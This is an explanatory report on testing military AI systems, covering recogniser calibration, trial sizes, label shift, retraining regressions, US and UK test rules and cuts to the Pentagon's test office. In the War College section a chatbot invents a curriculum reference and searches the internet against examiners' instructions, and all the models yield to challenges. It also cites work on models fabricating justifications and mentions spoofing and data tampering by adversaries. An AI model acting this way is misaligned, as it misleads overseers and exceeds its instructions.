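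Gaps in the training data can do more harm when the rest of the data is good. In another experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those ten was 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when no type had images at the test angle. The network labelled about nine in ten images of those ten types as one of the other 30. By the same logic, a recogniser trained on overhead images of trucks, but only side views of a new launcher, may well label the launcher a truck in an overhead image. Shaya calls these mistakes confident, although the experiment did not measure confidence scores.

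*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence as well as accuracy. It tested 16 image encoders, the part of a vision model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, on four collections of satellite and aerial images, and then added artificial cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent under moderate cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest. A fall is unsurprising when cloud hides the ground, but confidence did not fall far enough to match. Average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was below 0.04 on clear images but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, depending on the encoder. The encoders that were best calibrated on clear images were often not the best under cloud.

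The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number before converting them to percentages. For the recogniser's scores of 4, 1 and 0, dividing by two lowers "tank, 94%" to about 74%. Engineers choose the number using ordinary images, so the method does not account for cloud, and Lehmann and colleagues found that it could not make up for the damage. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Passing the least confident answers to a human did not solve the problem either, because many wrong answers came with high confidence.

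By contrast, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some recent image models are too cautious on familiar pictures and become better calibrated on altered ones. This is partly because distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets the models' initial underconfidence. The paper also found that results from everyday web photographs did not carry over reliably to medical images. Lehmann's results seem the better guide for the general, because satellite pictures are closer to a target recogniser's work than web photographs or medical images are. Still, the disagreement is a good reason to measure calibration on the system's own imagery.

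In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain the underlying problem to military readers without technical training, using a curve fitted to eleven data points. Where the points are dense, the curve stays close to the true values. In a wide gap between two points, it can be far from them, but it still gives a value and nothing marks that value as a guess.

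They also show how a low error rate adds up over many images. If a program is right on 95 percent of images and examines 30 images of one item, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5 percent. This calculation assumes that mistakes on the 30 images are independent. If the images all come from the same snowstorm, fewer items will have a mistake, but those that do will have many. Stadelmann and colleagues overstate their case when they write that an AI system will report any result "with optimistic confidence", since Hekler's models were cautious. With the recogniser, chance determines which picture comes next, and acceptance testing deals with that kind of chance.

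### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the general worries about one failure above all, a civilian bus that the recogniser labels as a launcher, and will accept the system only if it makes no such mistake in the trial. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The general wants a system with too high a rate to have only a small chance of passing, 1 − C, where C is the required confidence. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

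n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or just over 298, so the general needs 299 pictures of buses. For a rate below 0.1 percent, the general needs 2,995. Three divided by the failure rate is a good approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of chatbots. If the general decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, the number of pictures needed for the 1 percent limit rises from 299 to 473.

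The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate of 1 percent would pass this trial about one time in twenty. People easily misread it as a 95 percent chance that the system is good. A contractor who submitted ten different versions, each with that failure rate, would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through.

The formula also works only if the trials are independent draws from the conditions of use. A drone camera running at 30 frames a second produces 300 pictures in ten seconds, but if they all show the same bus, they are closer to one trial than to 300. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined this problem for laser scanners that detect cars. When they counted each continuous recording as one trial, neither of two widely used driving datasets had enough recordings to show that a detector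 met any of the error limits they considered. When they counted single frames, some detectors met a limit in one condition but exceeded it at long range or in rain. They conclude that meeting a target in one condition is not evidence about another, which needs its own test.

The other half of the requirement is that test cases be drawn from the conditions of use, which is very hard to do for a war. Suppose a tenth of the recogniser's real work will be in snow, where it mislabels half of all buses. Its overall failure rate will be at least 5 percent. It could still pass 299 summer trials, or even 2,995, without a mistake, and the formula can't correct for the missing snow footage. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes building a statistical model of the operating conditions and drawing test cases from it at random. This is sensible where someone can estimate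 how common each condition will be, as a city can for its own bus routes. Those estimates are mostly guesses for a war that has not started, against an enemy who will choose some of the conditions.

### When the target is rare

A test can also mislead if it uses the right kinds of vehicle in the wrong proportions. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of launchers and 90 percent of other vehicles. In a trial with 500 of each, it would flag 450 launchers and 50 other vehicles, so 90 percent of its alarms would be correct. In the field, it scans 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are launchers. It would flag about nine launchers and 99 other vehicles, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct.

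| | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: 500 launchers, 500 other vehicles | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Field: 10 launchers, 990 other vehicles | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The detector performs as well in the field as in the trial. It finds nine of the ten launchers but also flags 99 of the 990 other vehicles, so only nine of its 108 alarms are true. Launchers make up a different share of vehicles in the field than in the trial, which is called label shift. An officer who remembers "90 percent" from the trial report and treats each alarm as 90 percent likely to be a launcher overestimates the probability by a factor of about eleven.

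Accuracy is also a poor guide here. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99 percent of the vehicles correctly but find no launchers. For half the alarms to be true, the real detector would have to reduce the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent, while still finding nine launchers in ten.

Whether 108 alarms is a good result depends on how people use them. The detector could help an analyst who checks each alarm, because it cuts 1,000 pictures to 108 and misses only one launcher. But if a tired crew treats every alarm as a target, 99 of the 108 targets will not be launchers.

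### What retraining does to old evidence

Retraining changes the recogniser's weights, and no traceability table shows which of its answers will change as a result. The new version is usually better on average, but it can still fail on pictures that the old version got right. Researchers call these failures negative flips.

Suppose the old version labelled 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the new one labels 960. The developers may have fixed ten errors and caused none, or fixed 40 and caused 30. A report would show either as a gain of one percentage point. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) makes the same point about malware detectors with a toy example of two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, though one introduces errors in a tenth of the cases and the other in three tenths. If the 30 new errors all involve buses, the general's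 299 clean trials no longer show how the system in service performs.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of negative flips, which are cases the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. They studied updates to language models released between 2023 and 2025, testing the model's confidence and several measures of how far the new version differed from the old. No sign worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old version, but only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain. The models were small and the study did not cover image recognition. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where even pictures that the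 model labels with high confidence can be among the flips.

Testers can rerun stored pictures through a new version in minutes, and they should. That restores much of the lost evidence, provided the developers have not trained on the stored pictures or used them to choose between versions. Otherwise the pictures show only that the new version suits those pictures. Flight trials and exercises with live crews are slower to repeat, so evidence about how people use the system will tend to lag behind the weights. (Whether a retrained weapon needs a fresh senior review is a question about the rules.)

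### An opponent who looks for the gaps

The formula for n is based on failures that occur by chance, but an enemy has every reason to find the conditions in which the recogniser fails and then create them. The recogniser might miss launchers in only one of every thousand situations, including when they are covered with a certain pattern of netting. If the enemy learns this and puts the netting on every launcher, the miss rate rises from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent, even though the 2,995 trials without a failure were conducted properly.

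The Pentagon has worried for years that opponents could make AI programs detect targets that do not exist or miss ones that do (Reim, 2020, *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*). Kuntz adds that an enemy may tamper with the data a model learns from.

Testers can also search for weak points, and a good search provides far more evidence than random trials. Kaur illustrates this with made-up figures. Suppose a skilled team would break an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 random trials without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1 percent and one of 0.05 percent. But somebody has to estimate how good the team is, and the enemy may be better or have different ideas.

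Software can help testers search for failures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text can find groups of images on which a classifier of military vehicles fails systematically. It also explains that the search is harder for armed forces because their images tend to be of lower quality and cover fewer environments than academic collections. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) examines how likely the next output is to show a kind of failure that testers have never seen. Its method relies on independent test inputs, so it applies better to failures that occur by chance than to those an enemy causes deliberately.

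### Nobody tests ordinary software completely either

Supporters of learned systems can fairly point out that conventional software is never fully tested either. NASA describes its test coverage rule as a compromise between rigour and effort. It also warns that projects have had accidents after reusing software in a new setting without revalidating it. Even with conventional software, it is a mistake to assume that a program that passed its tests once will work anywhere.

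Aviation allows a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion working hours, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion runs by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure, or 95 years at one run a second. Engineers working on a conventional program can instead use logic to prove that whole classes of input cannot cause a failure, and if the remaining inputs are rare enough, they need no further trials.

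That option is much weaker for the recogniser, because nobody can write down in logic what a launcher looks like. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on neural networks in aircraft, cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient. Formal proof, monitoring during use and limits on the system's design each met only some of the objectives. So the reply is right that complete testing is the wrong standard, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of system can be checked equally well.

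A more modest aim is to know where the evidence holds and to use the system there. For radar images, Shaya proposes that the software compare each image's known angle with the angles in the training library and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This does not require a better network, and a similar rule would probably have flagged the Air Force's overhead images in 2021. Cropsey, an Air Force leader quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, similarly argues for narrow uses in which people still have a fair idea of what the answer should look like and can check it. Such limits work for conditions that somebody thought to list and the equipment can measure. They would not flag the coalition partner's Russian tanks, because sensors cannot measure a tank's allegiance.

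Run-time monitors are meant to catch some of what the list leaves out, by comparing incoming data with the training data and warning when they differ. The model's own confidence is a poor monitor, as the cloud experiments showed. Lehmann and colleagues also found that the internal representations of models trained on satellite images changed relatively little under cloud, even as the models lost accuracy. Their evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a monitor tracking those representations might have a weaker signal to detect. Computing power also limits monitoring. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) judges detectors on speed as well as on how well they detect a shift, because a drone may have to run them on board.

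Continuous testing shows more about how a system performs, as long as somebody finds out what the objects really were. A brigade may never learn what was under the camouflage netting, whereas a delivery company learns within the hour whether its software read an address correctly.

Together, these methods can justify confidence in a recogniser for particular sensors, angles, seasons and tasks, but they also mean the system will often give no answer. In Patel and Jung's experiments, the cut-offs that kept wrong detections within the limit after a change of conditions also threw out most of the correct ones. A recogniser that stays within that limit in the rain may therefore report only a few of the vehicles in front of it. Whether it is still worth having depends on how many vehicles the analysts would find without it. According to a National Academies study for the Air Force, users are expected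 to judge AI by this kind of comparison with their previous system.

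## Do military testing rules fit learned systems?

On paper, American and British testers mostly have to monitor learned systems and repeat the tests. The rules the two countries have issued since 2023 treat a system like the recogniser as something that will change in service, so they don't simply repeat the software assumption. But the American test manual excludes chatbots, neither country sets a general pass mark, and in 2025 the Pentagon sharply cut the office that oversees operational testing.

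### Which rules apply

In the United States, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how, according to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. For weapons, the highest-level rule is the department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which a 2026 order calls on the department to rewrite. The directive's third section governs the testing of autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

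The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so its testing rules don't apply if the general's recogniser runs on an unarmed drone and marks vehicles for analysts. If engineers build the same model, with identical weights, into an armed drone to point out targets to the operator, it becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon and must be tested under the directive. The Pentagon's operational test manual of December 2024 covers both uses, because it applies to AI-enabled systems whether or not they carry weapons.

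Britain's main document is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers decision support, object recognition in surveillance, and language models that handle personnel matters. It leaves out web search engines, predictive text on phones and office tools where the risk is low.

### Testing a model that changes

The Department of Defense's manual requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after fielding. Test plans must state how often developers train the model and how any change in its performance relates to earlier tests. The program manager must set criteria for when to retest the system once it is in service. Testers must also help detect drift in the incoming data and support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. They have to consider the effects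 of compressing a model too, since a recogniser compressed to fit a drone's small computer may not perform like the one in the laboratory.

The British rules are similar. After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns from new data. Users must also monitor whether the system still performs acceptably and whether conditions still match those it was approved for.

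Directive 3000.09 also provides for change. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, so the department treats easy retraining as a feature weapons should have. After the first operational test, any change needs "appropriate" testing to show that critical safety features have not degraded.

The directive's more detailed provisions fit conventional control software better than learned systems. They call for extra tests when a change creates a new operating state, and may call for a new test of the whole system when a change alters the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move between states. A weapon's states might be searching, tracking and engaging. Retraining could change which vehicles the recogniser labels as launchers during the search without adding a state or changing how the weapon moves between them. A program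 office that read the provisions narrowly could decide that the retrained model needs only a check of its safety features. The directive defines an operating state loosely enough to allow a stricter reading, so the amount of testing depends largely on the director of operational testing, who decides which extra tests to order.

Of the Department of Defense's testing documents, the 2025 guidebook comes closest to fitting learned systems, but it is only advice. It recommends that test teams get involved while developers are still building the model, and that they search for the worst case step by step, using each result to choose the next test. The usual measure of reliability, the average time between failures, suits parts that wear out, but a model's errors are unpredictable in both timing and size. Testers may therefore have to give decision makers much more information than they are used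 to receiving, including the system's whole performance history. A general would then get a file of results for each condition instead of a single figure such as "95 percent".

### Data and users

The manual divides data into four sets. Developers fit the model with training data and tune it with validation data. They share a third set, the test data, with the testers, and both use it to check the trained model. The testers keep the fourth set, the independent test data, to themselves, and nothing in it may appear in the other three. It must include examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't, and it should grow over time. The general should care most about this set, because developers can't tune a model to it.

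JSP 936 also requires separate data for independent checks. The ministry suggests that developers may need to over-represent rare classes so that the model learns to recognise them. That makes sense for training, but a trial with the same mix of classes would make alarms look more reliable than they are, as happened with the launcher detector. American test strategies must include precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and that figure is only as realistic as the mix of targets in the test data.

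The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour. This is very close to a direct test of users' mental models, something surveys of officers have lacked. But no equivalent rule requires anyone to check whether the general who approves the system can predict what it will do.

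### Who accepts the remaining risk

Testers measure the risk that remains, and someone else decides whether to accept it. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that accountability for the use of AI is not a testing function, though test results can help leaders decide. Directive 3000.09 defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but doesn't set those levels. The reviewing officials decide what is acceptable for weapons that need senior review, while other weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process.

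In Britain, who must approve a military AI system depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The organisation running a project can approve minor and moderate risks. Systems with the highest ratings go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry of Defence's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Every major organisation in the ministry has appointed such an officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

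Officials rate a risk by how serious it would be if its controls were "in place and working as intended". But with a learned system, the main uncertainty is often whether those controls work. If an official assumes that a monitor will warn of cloud or snow, the recogniser may get a low rating and never be reviewed by a more senior person who might have questioned the monitor.

The Ministry of Defence asks for confidence in a system in proportion to how heavily people will rely on it, and chose not to provide a scale of dependability. Where AI replaces people or older equipment, its supporters may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This standard is practical, provided someone has measured how well the analysts being replaced do their work.

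### Few rules for chatbots

The American manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for how well a whole task went. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. It has also left the issues generative AI raises to later editions of its guidebook, because testing such models is "still in its infancy". Department of Defense (2025), a companion guidebook, covers autonomous systems instead.

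The delay is understandable because the recogniser has one task and testers can mark each label right or wrong, whereas staff may ask a chatbot for almost anything, including tasks that its developers never trained it to do. But defence organisations have adopted language models without waiting for test procedures. The omission of reinforcement learning also matters, because the guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of the technique. Testers of these systems can use general testing policy, but the manual gives them no procedures designed for the technology.

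Some of the missing procedures would not be hard to start drafting. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* proposes benchmarks for models that suggest military options. Testers would check whether the options account for time, space and available forces well enough for an expert to refine them, and whether the model has built-in biases, such as excessive aggression.

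JSP 936 covers both kinds of AI, so the British rules don't have this gap. However, in a cover note, the ministry calls the document an "ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet the rules are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

### Can anyone predict how accurate an algorithm will be?

In 2023, when the Air Force was only beginning to adopt modern AI, a National Academies committee examined whether the service's test centre had the technical capability to test AI rigorously under realistic conditions. The Pentagon has since issued the manual and both guidebooks, so testers now have far more written guidance, but they still lack some of the methods and tools they need to follow it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, on the web page of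 its developmental test office, describes these as "still emerging".

In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a CSIS report of June 2025, Kuntz argues that the department is not on course to develop the tools it needs. She traces AI errors to flaws in the training data, the algorithm itself or the way users interpret its results. Individual programs sometimes measure such errors very well, but she finds no sign of department-wide metrics that could inform decisions in the field, in a command centre or in wargames. She considers the department's principles, such as that AI should be reliable and governable, worthy but far from enough.

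Kuntz's main example is a network that would find hundreds or thousands of targets across a whole theatre of war, assign a weapon to each and fire, in some cases without waiting for a human decision. She thinks the United States may need such a network to stop a fast invasion, of Taiwan for instance, and that this makes the missing tools urgent, because a commander can't responsibly switch it on without some idea of how often it will be wrong. She recommends that selected combatant commanders and the Pentagon's AI office develop competing sets of tools for a few years, after which the defence secretary would choose the most useful set.

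Kuntz relied on public evidence, so she could have missed classified work. I also doubt that anyone can build tools as powerful as she seems to want. The department says that no theory predicts where most learned systems will start to fail. Analysts could record accuracy by sensor, season and terrain in the same way for every program, and use those records to estimate how well a system would perform in a mix of those conditions. This would be a real improvement on data that each program keeps separately, but it would not predict performance against camouflage that the enemy has not yet invented.

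CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a more accurate recogniser might not help a brigade find more launchers if its analysts are already too busy to check the alarms.

### The cuts to the test office

Under American rules, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programs, sets standards for collecting data after fielding and orders extra tests when a weapon changes. The services' own agencies carry out most of the testing, and the director's office exists to check them. The director's office was created in response to fears that the services were not testing their weapons adequately (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

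On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with civilians on loan from the services sent back to them, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there, which he argued made it harder to get the best systems to the troops quickly. He expected the change to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

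There may have been another motive. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence program, had at least partly triggered the decision. The sources are unnamed, so this is weaker evidence than the memo, but the two explanations are compatible. Officials who think oversight causes delay would object to it most on a program they especially want.

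Critics doubt that the smaller office can do its job. The memo cut staffing by more than half and ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. Losing contractors could hurt AI testing in particular, because the manual requires test teams to include AI experts and few career testers have that background. In October 2025, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the reduction "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

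The best evidence on the effects comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2026 it found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. The office lost many of the action officers who assess individual programs, though it gained a technical director and a group for space and strategic warfare. With a staff of 45, including administrators, it has about one person for every four systems.

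Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result of the staff cuts. Such shortfalls are a particular problem with learned systems, because a crew can't tell from a recogniser's screen that it was never tested from overhead. The audit counts against Hegseth's argument, since officers who assess individual weapons are hard to describe as redundant, but the audit does not show that any AI system has failed because of the cuts.

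People can want weapons sooner without wanting less oversight. A 2025 War on the Rocks piece argued that faster buying needs faster test results, because troops have to trust what they receive. To get results faster, CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed test puts fewer lives at risk when the vehicle is uncrewed.

The House and Senate armed services committees both included provisions for teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models in their versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Such teams could write the missing procedures for language models, but they would be a poor substitute for an independent test office if they answered to the officials who wanted the models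 fielded.

### Gaps in the rules and failures to follow them

A problem reveals a gap in the rules only if a test team that followed every rule would have missed it. A team following today's rules would probably have found the problem with the target recogniser that the Air Force tried in 2021. The manual requires independent data to include conditions missing from the training data, and the British rules call for training data from sensors like those on the final system. If the same problem occurred now, someone would have skipped a rule, obtained an exception or lacked the people and data to comply.

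An American team could follow the manual exactly and never test whether a headquarters chatbot invents details in intelligence summaries, because the manual doesn't apply to chatbots. More staff wouldn't solve this until somebody wrote the procedures. When a weapon is retrained but its operating states stay the same, it is harder to tell whether the problem is the rules or the staffing, because the directive lets the director order a thorough retest but doesn't clearly require one. A director with 45 people may be less likely to notice that the new weights matter than one with a large technical staff.

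Outsiders will find it hard to learn which kind of failure is more common. In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending the public reports that might have shown this.

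## What goes wrong when an AI system is judged as if it were a person?

The American test manual doesn't cover chatbots, so an officer who wants to judge one needs another test, and the obvious choice is one written for people. Such tests work for people because human abilities tend to go together. An officer who can plan an air campaign can almost certainly read a weather report, and one who explains a plan clearly has usually understood it. After two good years on a commander's staff, an officer probably knows what the commander wants, and the commander knows what sort of mistakes the officer makes. All four inferences can fail for an AI system, even when it really did perform well.

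### Chatbots at the War College

In February and March 2026, teachers at the US Army War College gave four chatbots the oral examination that its students take after their core courses (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, 2026). A student answers three questions from a list of 12, speaking for about five minutes on each and then taking ten minutes of follow-up questions. Examiners grade how well the student integrates course concepts, thinks strategically and communicates. The chatbots ran in voice mode and answered two or three questions from the same list, without access to the course materials.

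On the first day, ChatGPT and Gemini each earned an A-. Over all three panels, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each averaged a B+, and Anthropic's Claude averaged an A. No panel failed any of them. Six of the eight examiners rated the chatbots' overall performance as average or better for a graduating student.

The passes are probably sound, but the exact grades are less certain. All the examiners knew they were grading AI, and Nagl, who co-wrote the article, sat on a panel. One examiner gave grades in the A range and then, in a later survey, predicted grades from below average to failing. The statistical test that separates Claude from the others also treats each category score as independent, although examiners gave several of those scores to the same performance. Claude still led on all three panels.

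An A-minus in the examination is better evidence about a colonel than about a chatbot. The examination counts for less than a tenth of a student's final grade, and the college already knows a lot about the student, who has typically served for decades and has just spent months in its classrooms. It doesn't need to check whether the colonel will stay coherent for half an hour or cite a nonexistent book as part of the reading list, but somebody does need to check these things with a chatbot. Boyce and colleagues accept that the examination measures a grasp of strategic frameworks, not the ability to make decisions with serious consequences, and write that graduates also need "everything the faculty never had to ask".

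The examiners noticed some of these gaps in ability anyway. ChatGPT cited an outdated acquisition process as current, made up a reference to the college's curriculum, and searched the internet after the examiners told it not to. Gemini gave the name of an Army concept when asked for the joint one. In a separate wargame at the college, a generative AI system did not point planners to Taiwan, a critical variable, because the scenario data did not mention it. An officer who could discuss deterrence at A-minus level would be very unlikely to leave out Taiwan.

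Teachers on several panels described Gemini as "a student who got tired", because its answers became repetitive and its voice garbled after 10 to 15 minutes. The comparison suggests that Gemini needs rest, which is the wrong remedy. The trial didn't establish the cause. If the problem was the length of the conversation, Gemini may recover as soon as someone opens a new one. The fault may also lie in the voice software and leave written answers unaffected.

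All four chatbots also tended to give way when an examiner challenged them. When an examiner pointed out a planning error, Claude replied, "Of course. You're right." That is a good answer if the examiner was right, so examiners would also have to challenge correct answers to find out whether a model responds to good arguments or just to pressure. Boyce and colleagues consider this tendency dangerous in high-stakes work, and commanders who test plans by attacking them should take the warning seriously. A human planner who drops a plan under challenge has probably seen a flaw in it, but a chatbot may drop a sound plan as readily as a flawed one.

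### Explanations and guesses

People find it hard to explain something clearly without understanding it, so a clear explanation is good evidence that a person understands. It is much weaker evidence that a language model does, because developers train these models to produce fluent text on almost any subject. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that a model may make up a justification for its recommendation to suit the user's expectations. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A commander who asks a chatbot "why?" as a safeguard may therefore become more confident in a bad plan.

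Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, puts more weight on what models write. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model had to assess the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then choose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The models wrote about what the opponent might believe and how to exploit it. Payne calls this "not anthropomorphism, but direct observation".

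Payne did observe the models' text directly, and some of it is competent strategic analysis. But the game required the models to write such assessments before every move, so it is unsurprising that they did. He leaves open whether the stated reasons shaped the decisions or "merely accompany them". A researcher could test this by altering a model's written assessment and checking whether its action changed.

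People also expect a competent colleague to admit when they don't know something, but not all chatbots do. At the War College, Claude declined to claim military service, whereas ChatGPT invented its reference to the curriculum.

A model that guesses less can be more useful than one that answers more questions correctly. Suppose an intelligence staff puts 100 questions about enemy missiles to two models. The first answers 80 correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20 (60 percent), and responds "I don't know" to the remaining eight. The second answers only 60 correctly, but it guesses wrongly on just two of the other 40 (5 percent) and responds "I don't know" to the remaining 38.

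| | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 12 | 8 | 87% |
| Second model | 60 | 2 | 38 | 97% |

The first model answers more questions correctly, but each answer it gives is less likely to be right. A staff with time to look up the missing answers should probably prefer the second. An officer who has learned from using one chatbot that "it tells you when it doesn't know" could be badly misled by another, or by a new version of the same one.

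### A general and his chatbot

In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, then commanding the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "chat" had become "really close lately". According to U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), he said he had been asking generative AI about leadership and individual decision-making, and was trying to build models of how people make personal decisions that also affect their organisation and its readiness. His command also used AI to write weekly reports and to make predictions about supplies and intelligence.

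The Blaze reported that Taylor was using the technology to make decisions that affected the people under his command, and that the Eighth Army later clarified his remarks. The transcript supports a narrower reading, since he described asking a chatbot how people make decisions and didn't mention asking it what orders to give. The phrase "really close" also doesn't show that he thought of it as a person. DefenseScoop points out that "chat" is a fashionable way to address a chatbot, so he may have been joking.

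The more general risk is that one conversation can drift from leadership advice to intelligence and then to orders. Probasco and colleagues criticise products that offer a "battle buddy" for all these tasks, because a conversational interface encourages users to see the system as something like a human companion. If a friend gave an officer good leadership advice, the officer might reasonably ask that friend about an enemy brigade too, since the friend would probably admit to knowing nothing about it. A chatbot that gave good leadership advice may answer the question about the brigade just as confidently, whether or not anyone has tested it on that subject.

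### Ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams spend two weeks building and trying out tools for battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, the task was to match weapons and aircraft to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as many plans per minute.

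Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Robert Claude, a Space Force major general, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can stop the sensor from detecting its target. A person who could write ten strike plans would very probably think of the weather. The tools would allow for it only if their developers, who had just two weeks, had built it in.

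Subtle mistakes also reduce the gain in speed, because an expert has to look for them. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each plan, whether it came from the machine or the staff. The machine's ten plans would then take just over ten minutes to write and check, and the staff's three would take 19. The machine would still be about six times as productive as the staff, but not 400 times.

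The official account is more favourable than the general's. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and says that in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. If so, a single flaw caused at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, so one flaw could ruin many plans before anyone noticed. One correction could also repair them all, whereas a commander whose planners kept forgetting about cloud would have to retrain each planner.

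Later results look better for the machines:

| Experiment | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | About 7 times as fast as staff | No more mistakes than staff, according to the Air Force |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | About 400 times as many plans per minute | "On par" with staff in the official account; some plans unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for staff | Best tool 97% valid, staff 48% |
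| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | No figure reported |
| DASH, July 2026 | "Significantly" faster | No figure reported |

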